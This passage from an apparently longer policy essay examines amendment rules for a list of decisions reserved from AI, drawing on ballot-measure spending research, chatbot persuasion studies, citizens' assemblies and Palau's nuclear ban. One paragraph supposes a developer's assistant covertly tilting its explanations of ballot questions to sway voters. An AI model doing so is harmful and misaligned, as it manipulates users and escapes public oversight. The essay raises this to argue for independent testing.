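| *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act*, as filed | 54 | 27 | 14 senators |
| Proposition 22 | 70 | 35 | 6 senators |

A simple majority of voters passed Proposition 22, the companies' law, but six senators can block any change the rest of the legislature wants to make. An AI developer could do the same with a reserved list. It might propose that a human must "confirm" every dismissal, and win public approval because the rule sounds like a protection. The proposal could also set the amendment threshold so high that the legislature could never require a human to make the decision instead of just confirming it.

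OpenAI's measure never reached the ballot. In February 2026, Common Sense Media met the groups that opposed it, and the sponsors then put it on hold and turned to the legislature, according to the encyclopedia entry *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*. Adam's Law followed in September. It is an ordinary statute, so a simple majority can revise it. The ballot measure may still have influenced the outcome by giving its sponsors something to bargain with, so a company may be able to benefit from the power to call a referendum without winning or even holding one.

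### Does money pass measures or mainly defeat them?

The passage of Proposition 22 suggests that enough spending can get a law passed, but campaigns with huge budgets also lose, as California's insurers did in 1988. Political scientists long thought that spending was much more effective at defeating measures than at passing them.

Elisabeth Gerber's *The Populist Paradox* (1999) is the best-known version of that view. She used campaign finance records from 168 ballot measures in eight US states and a survey of interest groups. Measures backed mainly by business did worse than those backed mainly by citizens. Business groups rarely managed to pass new laws by initiative, but they were much more successful at preserving existing law. Voters who feel unsure tend to vote No, so opponents of a measure only have to create doubt.

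On this view, referendums protect a reserved list well against removals. A developer would struggle to persuade voters to open criminal sentencing to AI. It could much more easily defeat a proposal to add a decision to the list, because voters can readily believe that a new restriction might raise prices or lengthen waiting times.

In *Is Spending More Potent For or Against a Proposition?* (2006), Thomas Stratmann questioned the asymmetry. Sponsors may spend more when their measure looks likely to fail, so heavy spending in favour can be correlated with defeat even if it wins votes. Stratmann compared parts of California where voters faced the same measures, from 2000 to 2004, but saw different amounts of television advertising. He found that advertising in favour was at least as productive as advertising against.

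John de Figueiredo, Chang Ho Ji and Thad Kousser reached a similar result by another method in *Financing Direct Democracy* (2011). They examined California initiatives from 1976 to 2004 and tried to isolate the part of spending that did not depend on how popular each measure was. Both sides' money had strong effects in opposite directions. They found the same pattern when they checked the result against early opinion polls for some of the measures.

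An experiment in Oregon supports them. In 2008 a political committee mailed voters its recommendations on that year's ballot measures, and Todd Rogers and Joel Middleton (2015) had it choose at random which precincts received them. The experiment involved about 18 per cent of the state's households. The mailing changed votes in both directions, and Rogers and Middleton estimate that two measures would have passed without the committee's campaign against them. Because the precincts were chosen at random, the measures' popularity can't explain the difference in votes.

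The later studies are more convincing than Gerber's about the effect of an extra dollar of spending. Her finding that businesses seldom pass laws through initiatives may still be true, because they often propose things that voters already dislike. But a developer's proposal to open asylum decisions to AI would probably not be unpopular from the start in some places, since voters have often been ungenerous to foreigners. All of these studies also come from American states with frequent initiatives and no cap on campaign spending, so they are weaker evidence about countries that limit each side's spending.

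### Persuasion by chatbot

Unlike insurers and taxi companies, AI developers have a product that can argue with each voter individually. Two large studies published in December 2025 tested how well this works.

For *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (*Nature*), Hause Lin and colleagues asked people to discuss an election with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. About 2,300 Americans took part before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters towards her by 3.9 points on a 100-point scale, several times the usual effect of a television advertisement. A chatbot supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters towards him by about 1.5 points. In later experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the chatbots moved opposing voters by around 10 points.

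In the part of the study most relevant to a reserved list, Lin and colleagues had Massachusetts residents talk to a chatbot about a real 2024 ballot measure to legalise some psychedelic drugs, and again found large effects. People usually know less about a ballot measure than about a presidential candidate and can rely less on party loyalty, so they are easier to persuade. The same is probably true of votes on the reserved list, since few voters have a settled opinion on whether software should decide disability benefit claims.

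The other study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, published in *Science*, was much larger. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss 707 political issues with 19 AI models. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51 per cent, and changing its instructions did so by up to 27 per cent. Giving the model personal information about the user made little difference. The most persuasive set-up moved people by an average of almost 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by about 26 points if they had disagreed at the start. More than a third of the effect remained a month later.

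In both studies, the chatbots persuaded mainly by offering many facts and claims. In Hackenburg's experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Voters usually protect themselves by noticing who is speaking, but that defence is weaker here because a long list of plausible figures about error rates does not sound like advertising, and hardly anyone will check it.

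Researchers pay study participants to talk to a chatbot, but real voters can ignore one. Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to account for this in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*. They estimated that a campaign would pay $48 to $74 per voter persuaded by chatbot, compared with about $100 by traditional methods, but that traditional methods were still much easier to use on a large scale.

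Suppose 5 million people vote on removing a decision from the list, and 48 per cent are in favour. The developers need to win over about 100,000 voters. At those prices, this would cost between $5 million and $7.4 million by chatbot and $10 million by other means, roughly what OpenAI was prepared to put into its California measure. An equally active opponent would raise the cost, as the union did in the 300-seat chamber.

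The estimate assumes that a campaign has to find an audience, but a developer whose assistant answers hundreds of millions of people already has one. The assistant could lean slightly to one side when voters ask it to explain a ballot question, and no advertising register would record this. In an experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023), 1,506 people wrote a short text on whether social media is good for society, some with an AI assistant that favoured one answer. The assistant changed what its users wrote and the opinions they gave afterwards. There is no public evidence that any developer has tried this in a referendum, and doing so would risk its reputation. But outsiders would find it hard to detect, so a referendum law should let independent researchers test how the main assistants answer questions about each proposal before the vote.

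Hidden sponsorship is already a problem. In Texas, a branch of the AI super PAC Leading the Future spent about $372,000 on an advertisement that praised a congressional candidate as a "Trump conservative" and did not mention AI regulation, according to the Texas Tribune (2026). The network has also sent more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware, and a watchdog says this breaks disclosure rules (reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026).

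### Paying for the assembly

A citizens' assembly seems the hardest body to influence, because nobody can win over its members before they are chosen by lot. But if 45 of 100 members already favour opening a decision to AI, a lobby needs only six more for a majority, and pressing members individually would be worthwhile if it knew their names. The organisers should therefore keep the names confidential until the vote and require members to report any attempt to lobby them.

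A lobbyist who can't reach the members of a citizens' assembly can still supply the experts who advise them or offer to pay for the whole assembly. The largest AI developers have already sponsored their own public consultations, though none concerned law.

Meta's 2023 Community Forum brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran it with reputable methods, including balanced briefing papers and a survey before and after. Meta chose the subject, which was how AI chatbots should give advice and interact with people. Participants could say which kind of chatbot they preferred but had little opportunity to say that only humans should give some advice.

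OpenAI took a less direct role the same year, giving ten teams $100,000 each to develop ways for the public to influence AI behaviour. In 2025 it asked about 1,000 people around the world to judge its models' answers. It compared their views with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and then decided which of the resulting suggestions to adopt.

Anthropic went furthest in letting the public write rules. With the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, it invited about 1,000 Americans in 2023 to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. About half of the resulting principles overlapped with those Anthropic had written. The company trained an experimental model on the public's principles and found it as capable as a comparison model, with less social bias. Anthropic later added one of these principles,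 on respect for disabled people, to the rules for its commercial models.

These exercises were genuine, and Anthropic's in particular gave participants real freedom over content. But in every case the company set the subject and kept the final decision, which is reasonable when the subject is its own product. The same arrangement for a reserved list would give the developer control over a question about its own market. If a developer paid for an assembly, the losing side would have an obvious reason to reject the result, even if the assembly was fair.

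A citizens' assembly's technical evidence is harder to keep independent of AI developers than its funding. Many leading AI experts work for developers, used to, or depend on them for funding or access to models. Excluding them all would leave members poorly informed. Letting each side choose its own experts would help, and every expert should declare any income from AI companies. Members will probably also go home and ask a developer's chatbot to explain the briefing papers. The organisers could provide several assistants from rival developers, or pay staff to answer questions instead.

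When an assembly only gives advice, an industry can also wait until it has finished and then lobby the people who decide which proposals to adopt. The French watchdog Observatoire des multinationales described in 2021 how airlines, carmakers and advertisers worked against the climate convention's proposals while ministers and parliament were cutting them back. A developer that already has access to ministers may find this cheaper than trying to influence 150 assembly members.

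### Where each body is most exposed

Each amendment rule needs a different protection against lobbying.

| Body | Weakest point | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative supermajority | A lobby with a third of the chamber can block any addition, and access lets it write exceptions into the text | A recorded vote on every proposed addition, a public register of meetings, and public funding for groups that represent the people affected |
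| Repeated votes | To stop an addition, a lobby has to win only one of the votes, and it can use the wait to prepare | Fixed dates for every vote, with fresh disclosure of lobbying and campaign money before each one |
| Referendum | Whoever pays for a proposal can write its text, including how hard it will be to amend | One amendment rule for all measures on the list, the real funders' names on the ballot paper, and independent tests of AI assistants before the vote |
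| Citizens' assembly | A developer can fund the process or supply the experts, or lobby ministers afterwards | Public money only, experts chosen by both sides, members' names confidential until the vote, and a recorded vote in parliament on the assembly's exact wording |

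## Should opening a decision to AI be harder than closing one?

A two-thirds rule protects the reserved list against removals, but in a 300-seat chamber it also lets a lobby with 101 votes block every addition. A legislature could avoid this by letting an ordinary majority add a decision to the list but requiring two thirds to remove one. The lobby would then need 150 votes to block an addition and 200 to remove a decision.

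The usual argument for making it harder to open a decision to AI than to close one is that wrongly keeping it closed is easier to correct. Lawmakers who make that mistake can open the decision the next year, after a year of slower or more expensive decisions. If they wrongly open it, the human staff may have left by the time anyone notices. Keeping a decision closed also makes it easier to learn how AI compares with humans, because an agency can run an AI system alongside its caseworkers without acting on its answers. After the caseworkers leave, the agency has no human decisions to compare with the AI's.

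### How sure should lawmakers be?

Suppose lawmakers are unsure whether AI can safely make a certain kind of decision, and let *p* be the probability that it can. *H* is the harm if they open the decision to AI and AI turns out to be unsafe. *D* is the loss if they keep the decision closed although AI would have been safe. The expected loss is (1 − *p*)*H* if they open it and *pD* if they keep it closed. Opening it is better when *pD* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, which means *p* is greater than *H*/(*H* + *D*).

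If unsafe AI would do 3 units of harm a year, and lawmakers would need three years to notice and close the decision again, *H* is 9. If keeping the reservation would do 1 unit of harm a year, and lawmakers can vote again after a year, *D* is 1. They should then remove the reservation only if they are more than 90 per cent sure that AI is safe.

The same figures apply when the decision is already open. A legislator who is 80 per cent sure that AI makes it safely faces an expected loss of 1.8 (0.2 × 9) if it stays open and 0.8 (0.8 × 1) if it is closed, so she should vote to close it. A moderate suspicion is enough to justify adding a decision to the list, while removing one requires near certainty that AI will make it safely.

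A chamber can require 90 per cent certainty before removing a decision from the list without requiring 90 per cent of its members to agree. If each member votes for removal only when she is at least 90 per cent sure it is safe, an ordinary majority is enough to meet that standard. Agreement among members is also evidence. Suppose that removal at first seems equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that each of 100 members independently reaches the right answer 60 per cent of the time. Each vote for "safe" multiplies the odds that removal is safe by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each vote for "unsafe" divides them by 1.5. A vote of 53 to 47 for "safe" therefore puts the odds at 1.5⁶, or about 11 to 1, a probability of 92 per cent.

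Real legislators read the same reports and follow their parties, so 53 votes are much weaker evidence than that. Legislators may also care too little about harm to defendants or benefit claimants. These are better reasons than the 90 per cent figure for requiring a larger majority, though neither yields an exact threshold.

### When keeping a human does the harm

The test depends heavily on *D*, which may be far larger than 1. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its AI system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI correctly diagnosed 83 per cent and physicians with reference materials correctly diagnosed 36 per cent. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent.

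If the same gap held in hospitals, 47 fewer patients in every 100 would get a correct diagnosis under a law reserving very hard diagnoses for physicians like these. Some patients would die as a result, and no later vote could correct that, so the argument from irreversible mistakes can also favour removing a decision from the closed list. If *D* is 3 and *H* is 1, lawmakers should open the decision as soon as they are more than 25 per cent sure that AI is safe.

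Defenders of the reservation can reply that a doctor may consult the AI and still make the decision. *D* is then only the gap between the AI alone and a doctor who uses it. A 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, suggests that this gap is not small. Fifty doctors worked on written cases, and half of the doctors had access to GPT-4. Those with access scored 76 per cent and the others 74, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points more than the doctors without it. Doctors have had more practice with such tools since then, and a simulated patient is easier than a real one, who may forget a symptom or refuse a test. Still, the tradition of leaving these decisions to humans is no reason to assume that *D* is small.

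The argument supports making removal somewhat harder than addition, but it weakens as removal gets harder. In the first example, *D* was 1 because lawmakers could vote again after a year. If a two-thirds rule keeps a needless reservation in place for nine years, *D* rises to 9 and the required confidence falls to 50 per cent.

Unequal thresholds would also let one generation bind the next. Suppose closing a decision took a simple majority and opening one took two-thirds. In the last week before an election, 51 members out of 100 could close insurance claims to AI. If 60 members of the new chamber wanted to reopen them, they would be seven votes short. The list would tend to grow over the decades, because a brief majority could add decisions that only a broad consensus could remove. Voters in 2045 might live under rules based on the AI systems of 2027.

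### Palau's ban on nuclear materials

The Pacific island country of Palau once made a ban very hard to lift. The ban covered materials rather than decisions, and the pressure to lift it came largely from a foreign government rather than an industry. But the case shows in detail how people behave when a majority wants to lift a ban but falls short of the required threshold.

In the 1980s Palau was a United Nations trust territory administered by the United States, with about 11,000 registered voters. Its constitution (Constitute Project, *Palau 1981 (rev. 1992)*, 1981) bans the use, testing, storage or disposal of nuclear weapons, power plants or waste there unless three quarters of the votes in a referendum on that specific question allow it. Another clause requires the same share for any treaty that permits such weapons.

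In March 1979, before the ban became law, the American ambassador cabled Palau's constitutional convention to say that the clause could keep US warships out and to urge it to drop the idea (Slocum 1990, *The Last Trusteeship*). The convention refused, and 92 per cent of voters approved its draft that July. Palau's legislature, worried about its negotiations with Washington, then voided the result and offered voters a version that suited the Americans. Only 31 per cent accepted it. In July 1980 the original text, including the three-quarters rule, won 78 per cent of the vote, which was above the threshold the rule set.

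The negotiations produced a Compact of Free Association. It offered Palau about $460 million over fifteen years, and gave the United States control of defence and the right to bring in ships that might carry nuclear weapons. Palauans voted on it eight times.

| Date | Proposal | In favour | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February 1983 | Compact | 62.1% | Below 75% |
| 4 September 1984 | Compact | 67.1% | Below 75% |
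| 21 February 1986 | Reworded compact | 72.2% | Below 75% |
| 2 December 1986 | Compact | 66.0% | Below 75% |
| 30 June 1987 | Compact | 67.6% | Below 75% |
| 4 August 1987 | Amendment lowering the threshold | 73.3% | Void, the courts ruled |
| 21 August 1987 | Compact | 73.0% | Below 75%, which still applied |
| 6 February 1990 | Compact | 60.8% | Below 75% |
| 4 November 1992 | Amendment lowering the threshold | 62.4% | Passed |
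| 9 November 1993 | Compact | 68.4% | Passed by the new simple majority |

After the first vote, both governments declared the compact approved, although only 53 per cent had said yes to a separate question on nuclear materials. Palau's Supreme Court ruled that three quarters had to approve. In February 1986 the compact fell 198 votes short, but President Lazarus Salii declared victory. In September the court again ruled that it had failed.

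The government campaigned hard before the next vote, but support fell by six points. According to Cultural Survival's *Banning Nuclear Weapons*, written by one of the observers, a minister ordered civil servants to campaign for the compact, and an education official closed the public schools and told teachers to do the same. Most of a $275,000 American grant went to setting up "Yes" headquarters. Another minister later assured staff that they could vote as they wished.

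In the summer of 1987 the conflict became violent. After the fifth defeat, Salii laid off about two thirds of the government's employees, saying there was no money to pay them. Many blamed the compact's opponents, some of whom received death threats or had their homes firebombed. In August the government held a referendum on an amendment to let a simple majority approve the compact, and then a sixth vote on the compact itself. Opponents challenged the amendment in court. The chief justice withdrew from the case after threats against his family. In September somebody murdered the father of one plaintiff, and two days later the plaintiffs dropped their suit. In 1988 a judge found that violence had forced them to drop the suit and let them reopen the case.

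The plaintiffs won because the courts held that the legislature had ignored the constitution's amendment procedure, which required three quarters of each house to propose the change and voters to decide it at a regular general election. But Slocum explains that the appeal judges also called a 75 per cent vote "well nigh impossible" and still allowed for a properly proposed amendment. That amendment would need only a majority of voters and a majority in three quarters of the states.

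Washington encouraged Palau to take this route. Shuster (1993), in *Micronesia in Review*, reports that in November 1991 a State Department official told Palau's leaders that the United States would not favour changes to the compact before Palau amended its constitution. Supporters gathered about 3,300 signatures for an amendment. The new president, Ngiratkel Etpison, tried to call the referendum by executive order, but the court stopped him four days before the vote because that power belonged to the legislature. The legislature then scheduled the referendum for the day of the November 1992 general election. The amendment passed, and a year later so did the compact, with 5,081 votes in favour, two more than it received when it failed in February 1986.

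### Limits on repeat votes

Palau's three-quarters rule held for a decade against money, layoffs and murder. It also let 27 to 39 per cent of voters delay a treaty that the majority supported in every vote, in a poor country that needed the income. People who feared nuclear weapons will think the delay was justified, but people who lost their wages may disagree.

The compact's supporters could try again after each of their seven defeats, but a single defeat was final for its opponents. If a proposal has a 10 per cent chance of passing each time and the votes are independent, it has a 57 per cent chance of passing at least once in eight attempts. In Palau, repeated votes never got the compact to 75 per cent. But every new vote was another occasion for pressure, and turnout fell from 82 per cent in December 1986 to 64 per cent in 1993. Campaigners, in a pamphlet excerpted in WISE International's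 *Palau*, blamed the repeated votes for "disillusionment, cynicism and apathy".

Opponents asked the Supreme Court to treat the repeated votes as coercion. In *Wong v Nakamura*, Chief Justice Ngiraklsong (1994) rejected the claim because the opponents had no evidence that the repetition had led anyone to vote for the compact, and their own lawyer admitted he didn't think he could prove it. Courts are therefore unlikely to stop repeat votes unless the law sets a limit in advance. Palau's constitution sets such a limit on recalls by letting voters try to recall a legislator only once per term.

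If an attempt to open a decision to AI fails, nobody should be able to propose opening the same decision again for several years, even in different wording. This would delay good proposals too. An independent body, but not the proposal's sponsors, could shorten the wait if a new trial of the AI system produced clearly better results.

### A rule that protects itself

The ban's weakest point was the rule for changing the threshold. Lifting the ban required the approval of three quarters of voters, but a simple majority of voters and enough states could remove that requirement. Politicians in Hungary and Belgium used similar loopholes.

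In *Choosing How to Choose* (2004), the economists Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson call a voting rule "self-stable" if no other rule can defeat it in a vote held under its own terms. Suppose a chamber of 100 uses simple majorities, and 60 members would prefer a two-thirds rule. Simple majority is not self-stable, because the 60 can vote to replace it. The two-thirds rule is self-stable, because the 40 who dislike it don't have the 67 votes needed to change it back.

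If Palau had required three quarters of voters to change its three-quarters rule, both amendments would have failed, since the first received 73.3 per cent and the second 62.4 per cent. A reserved list needs the same protection, so that changing the threshold for amending the list requires a vote that meets that threshold.

Barberà and Jackson warn that some groups have no self-stable voting rule if they use one threshold for everything, because whichever threshold they choose, enough members would vote to replace it. A constitution can always solve this by setting a separate, higher threshold for changing the voting rule.

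But a voting rule can be stable without being good. If changing it takes unanimity, a single supporter can preserve a terrible rule. Locking in a threshold also makes its first adoption more important. In the chamber of 100, the 60 members could impose a rule that 60 later members could not repeal. It would be fairer to require that a threshold be approved by at least the share of votes it sets before it binds anyone, as Palau's was with 78 per cent.

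The 1992 amendment was also narrow, exempting only the compact and its related agreements from the 75 per cent rule, and only while they conflict with the constitution. The rule still applies to every other nuclear proposal in Palau. Lawmakers who open a decision to AI could copy this by exempting one use, such as renewing an existing disability benefit, and leaving the rest of the reservation intact.

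### Conditions for lifting a ban

Some proposals to restrict AI state in advance the conditions for ending the restriction. The best-known ones would limit what people can build rather than which decisions they can delegate, so they are useful here mainly as examples of how to word such conditions.

| Proposal | What it would stop | What would end the ban | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support | Not specified |
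| *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, March 2026 | Building or upgrading AI data centres | Laws that meet a list of conditions and expressly end the ban | Congress |
| *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, September 2026 | Developing or deploying superintelligence | No condition given | Congress, by repeal |
| The same bill's separate pause | Developing advanced AI | Safety rules from a new federal department | The department |

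The *Statement on Superintelligence*, organised by the Future of Life Institute, would keep the ban until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". These conditions correspond roughly to the two parts of the test, since scientists can estimate *p* and the public can judge how much *H* and *D* matter. But the *Statement* gives no way to measure either condition. If 70 per cent of AI researchers thought superintelligence safe, people would disagree about whether that was a consensus, and whoever settled the disagreement would in effect control the ban.

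Senator Bernie Sanders's U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would let data centre construction resume only after Congress had passed laws on the federal review of AI products, the sharing of economic gains and the effects of data centres on local communities. One of those laws would also have to state expressly that it ended the moratorium. These conditions wouldn't bind a later Congress, which could repeal the act by ordinary majority. The express-words requirement is more useful, because it would stop a company from arguing in court that some other law had ended the ban by implication. A reserved list could easily include the same clause.

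*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, combines a ban and a pause. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes the ban as permanent and the pause as temporary, and considers the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive humans or modify their own functions.

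"Permanent" here means that the bill sets no end date. Congress could still repeal the ban by ordinary legislation. The pause would be easier to end, because the new department could end it by issuing rules, without another vote in Congress. A president who wanted development to resume could appoint a department head who agreed.

Conditions for opening a reserved decision can be more precise, because humans already make the decision and their performance is measurable. A law could bar parliament from voting to open asylum claims to AI until a system has matched human caseworkers' error rate for every nationality in a published trial. Meeting this condition should permit the vote but not replace it, because otherwise whoever designed the trial would decide instead of parliament.

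### Additions that lapse unless confirmed

A provisional addition takes effect at once and ends after a fixed time unless lawmakers confirm it. This suits AI because new uses appear faster than most legislatures can study them. If an ordinary majority closed dismissals to AI for two years, employers would have to stop using dismissal software immediately, and inspectors and researchers would have two years to collect evidence. Dismissals would reopen to AI if the confirming vote failed.

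Britain has used this method on new recreational drugs, whose makers can change a molecule faster than Parliament can pass a law. Since 2011 ministers have been able to ban a substance for up to a year while expert advisers examine it, and the order lapses early if Parliament doesn't approve it. Ministers first used the power in April 2012 to ban methoxetamine, a ketamine substitute, and a permanent ban followed in February 2013.

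Making additions provisional also answers part of the objection about binding later majorities. The 51 members who close insurance claims to AI in the week before an election could do so for only two years, and the reservation would have no protection against removal until the new chamber confirmed it.

The threshold for confirmation is harder to choose. If it is two thirds, a lobby with the support of 101 members of the 300-seat chamber can make every addition lapse. If it is an ordinary majority, a reservation with 51 per cent support would then take two thirds to remove. One solution is to require the same share of votes to remove a reservation as confirmed it, so one confirmed by 55 per cent could be removed by 55 per cent.

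Lawmakers could also abuse the method by passing the same provisional addition every two years without ever holding the confirming vote. The rule against repeat votes should therefore apply to additions too, so that for several years after a reservation lapses, it can return only with full confirmation.

### Expiry dates and the Swiss crop moratorium

An expiry date can apply to confirmed reservations too. Thomas Jefferson proposed one for all laws in a letter to James Madison in September 1789. He calculated from mortality tables that most adults alive at any time would be dead within about 19 years, and concluded that no law should last longer than that without renewal. He argued that expiry was better than relying on the power to repeal, because factions and personal interests can stop a majority from repealing a law. Madison replied that laws which kept expiring would make property and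 contracts insecure, and that people who leave a law in place can be assumed to accept it.

A ban with an expiry date can last well beyond its original term. In November 2005, 55.7 per cent of Swiss voters and every canton approved a five-year ban on growing genetically modified crops commercially, against the advice of the government and parliament. Research trials stayed legal. Parliament has since extended the ban five times by ordinary law, to 2013, 2017, 2021, 2025 and now the end of 2030, when it will have lasted 25 years.

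The Swiss parliament extended its moratorium on genetically modified crops in December 2012, even though a national research programme had reported that year that genetically modified plants posed no particular risk to health or the environment. Elected majorities reconsidered the question every few years, and many farmers and consumers still wanted Swiss farming to be free of modified crops, so the extension doesn't prove that temporary bans become permanent by habit. Keeping the ban also had few drawbacks, because few farmers wanted to grow such crops. A ban on letting AI approve medical treatment would have much more obvious drawbacks, so its renewal would probably be less routine.

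The opposite happened to the American ban on certain semi-automatic rifles, which Congress passed in 1994 with a ten-year limit. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add an extension of the ban to another bill, but then rejected that bill. The House never voted on an extension, and the ban expired in September.

An expiry date therefore helps those who want a decision opened to AI, because the reservation lapses if nothing happens. A developer, for example, could delay the renewal until the reservation ran out instead of having to win a removal vote. If a reserved list has expiry dates, the law should guarantee a recorded vote on each renewal, separate from any other bill, and keep the reservation in force until that vote takes place. An ordinary majority should be enough to renew, because a higher threshold would make it easier to open a decision by blocking its renewal than by voting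 to open it.

### Who decides whether a change opens or closes?

Unequal thresholds give sponsors a reason to disguise removals from the list. If adding a decision takes 51 votes and removing one takes 67, the sponsors of a removal will try to present it as a clarification, or even as an addition.

Palau's courts dealt with this in 1986. After two defeats, the negotiators rewrote the compact so that the United States promised not to "use, test, store or dispose of" nuclear weapons in Palau. The next clause let it operate "nuclear capable" vessels there without confirming or denying that they carried such weapons. Palau's government argued that the compact no longer required a three-quarters vote. The court disagreed, in an opinion reproduced in *Communication from Ms. Anne E. Simon, Staff Attorney, Center for Constitutional Rights* (1986). It noted that nuclear powers themselves describe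 deterrence as the main purpose of their weapons, and reasoned that a weapon is therefore in use wherever it is present as a deterrent. After examining the records of the constitutional convention, the judges concluded that the voters had meant to control this kind of visit.

California had a similar dispute over Proposition 103, a 1988 insurance measure that legislators may amend only to further its purposes. In 1990 they exempted surety insurance from the measure's price controls and declared that the exemption furthered its purposes. The state Supreme Court struck down the exemption in 1995, in *Amwest v. Wilson*.

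A workable test compares what AI may do before and after the change. If the new text lets AI make even one kind of decision that it could not make before, the change is a removal and needs the higher threshold. If the text also closes other decisions, lawmakers should vote on the two parts separately. The test has to cover definitions as well, because a narrower definition of "AI system" could open every decision on the list to software that no longer counts as AI. Abolishing the penalties should also need the higher threshold, even though the list would stay the same, because companies could then ignore it without being punished.

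The legislature's majority shouldn't apply this test, since it may want the lower threshold. Courts are better placed to apply it, but the Palauan ruling came seven months after the vote and the Californian one five years after the law. In that time, an employer could have dismissed the people who used to make the decisions. A court could instead rule before a change takes effect, as France's Constitutional Council does with new laws, normally within a month. But a government that had packed the court, as Fidesz did in Hungary, would still get the ruling it wanted.

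## Whose decision would people accept as legitimate?

Even when an amendment rule is safe from lobbyists and loopholes, the losing side may believe that the wrong people decided. Researchers can measure whether the losers accept the result anyway, but whether they are right about who should have decided is a moral question. Public acceptance doesn't establish a right to decide, since a popular general can be widely accepted without any right to rule. A fair court can also lose public acceptance by acquitting a hated defendant.

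### Which body has the right to decide?

Elected legislators can claim a right to change the reserved list because voters chose them and can remove them. If a parliament lets AI decide benefit claims and it wrongly refuses thousands of people, voters can elect an opposition that promises to put those decisions back on the list. Voters cannot remove the members of a citizens' assembly, whose role ends when the assembly does.

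The threat of removal is weak on any single issue, though. A voter who dislikes a party's position on automated sentencing may still vote for that party because of taxes. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero thinks elections have a deeper fault. In *The Promise and Peril of Single-Issue Legislatures* (2021), he argues that modern policy is so complicated that most voters reasonably don't follow it, and that politicians are easy to capture when nobody is watching them.

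Legislators also differ from the people they represent. In an interview for Rutgers' *Are Politics Broken?*, Guerrero described the US Congress as 80 per cent male and 80 per cent white, with far more than its share of millionaires and lawyers. Women have since come to hold more than a quarter of the seats. If few members have ever claimed a disability benefit, they may underestimate how hard it is to dispute a decision about one with software. Requiring a two-thirds majority doesn't make legislators more representative, and it adds the objection that some votes count for more than others. Requiring a second vote after an election at least lets the public replace members who supported the change.

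In a referendum, every voter has an equal say. The political theorist Daniela Cammack also argues, in a 2022 symposium introduced by Jane Mansbridge, that if everyone who wanted to take part could do so, we can infer that those who stayed away were content to let others decide. We can't infer this about people left out by a lottery. But most voters have little chance to study the question or discuss it with anyone who disagrees, and a ballot paper doesn't record their reasons. A claimant who loses her human caseworker would learn that, say, 54 per cent of voters wanted this, but not why.

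Hélène Landemore, whose book *Open Democracy* was the subject of the symposium, thinks people drawn by lot represent the public better than politicians do, because everyone has the same chance of being invited and the group includes people with experiences that elections tend to filter out. She therefore expects the group's proposals to be better and closer to what the public wants.

Guerrero would go further and replace elected legislatures. *Lottocracy* (Greene, 2026) describes his plan for 20 legislatures drawn by lot, each responsible for a single policy area. At the US federal level, each would have 450 members, and 3,000 new people would join across all 20 every year, so each member would serve for three years. Technology could have its own legislature, whose members would have far longer to learn about AI than the four days of the Swiss assembly.

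Guerrero judges a political system mainly by whether it solves problems and finds the right policy. In *Lottocracy*, a critical review in Boston Review, the philosopher Niko Kolodny agrees that this matters but doubts that it makes a system democratic. A body might be excellent at working out which decisions AI can make safely and still have no right to impose its answer on everyone else.

### Lafont's case against binding assemblies

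In her book *Democracy without Shortcuts*, Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, makes the best-known argument against giving assemblies the final say. She argues that because laws coerce people, those who support a law owe the people who must obey it reasons that they could come to accept. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Lafont (2020) adds that scientists may ignore a view disproved long ago, but citizens who make laws may not ignore a fellow citizen who still holds such a view, because that person has to live under the result.

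Supporters of citizens' assemblies usually claim that the members resemble the public and that they have studied the question. Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, calls these claims the "mirror" and the "filter" and argues that nobody can rely on both at once.

Better judgement is a weak reason to let a citizens' assembly decide. Its members may judge a question better than other people because they have studied it, but a panel of experts might judge it better still. The same reasoning would let organisers add knowledgeable foreigners, or exclude citizens with strong prejudices, as courts do when they select jurors. A cross-section of the population is very unlikely to be the best judge of every question. The reasoning also implies that uninformed voters shouldn't choose governments.

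Even if an assembly gets to decide because its members are like everyone else, they don't necessarily share any particular outsider's values. Lafont accepts that they are ordinary people who are unlikely to have hidden agendas. But suppose that, after hearing the same experts, 60 of 100 members vote to open asylum claims to AI and 40 vote against. An outsider can't tell which group she would have joined. She could read the evidence and make up her own mind, but then she is trusting herself rather than the assembly.

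Studying the question also makes the members less like the public. People usually hold assemblies because they expect the members to change their minds, and the more the members do so, the less they can claim to speak for people who haven't. Lafont concludes that a binding assembly would force everyone else to defer "blindly", meaning with no reason to expect the decision to match the one they would have made themselves with the same information and their own values. Choosing a party by tossing a coin is blind in this sense, but voting for one because you share its aims isn't, even if you know little about its policies.

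### How well does the argument hold up?

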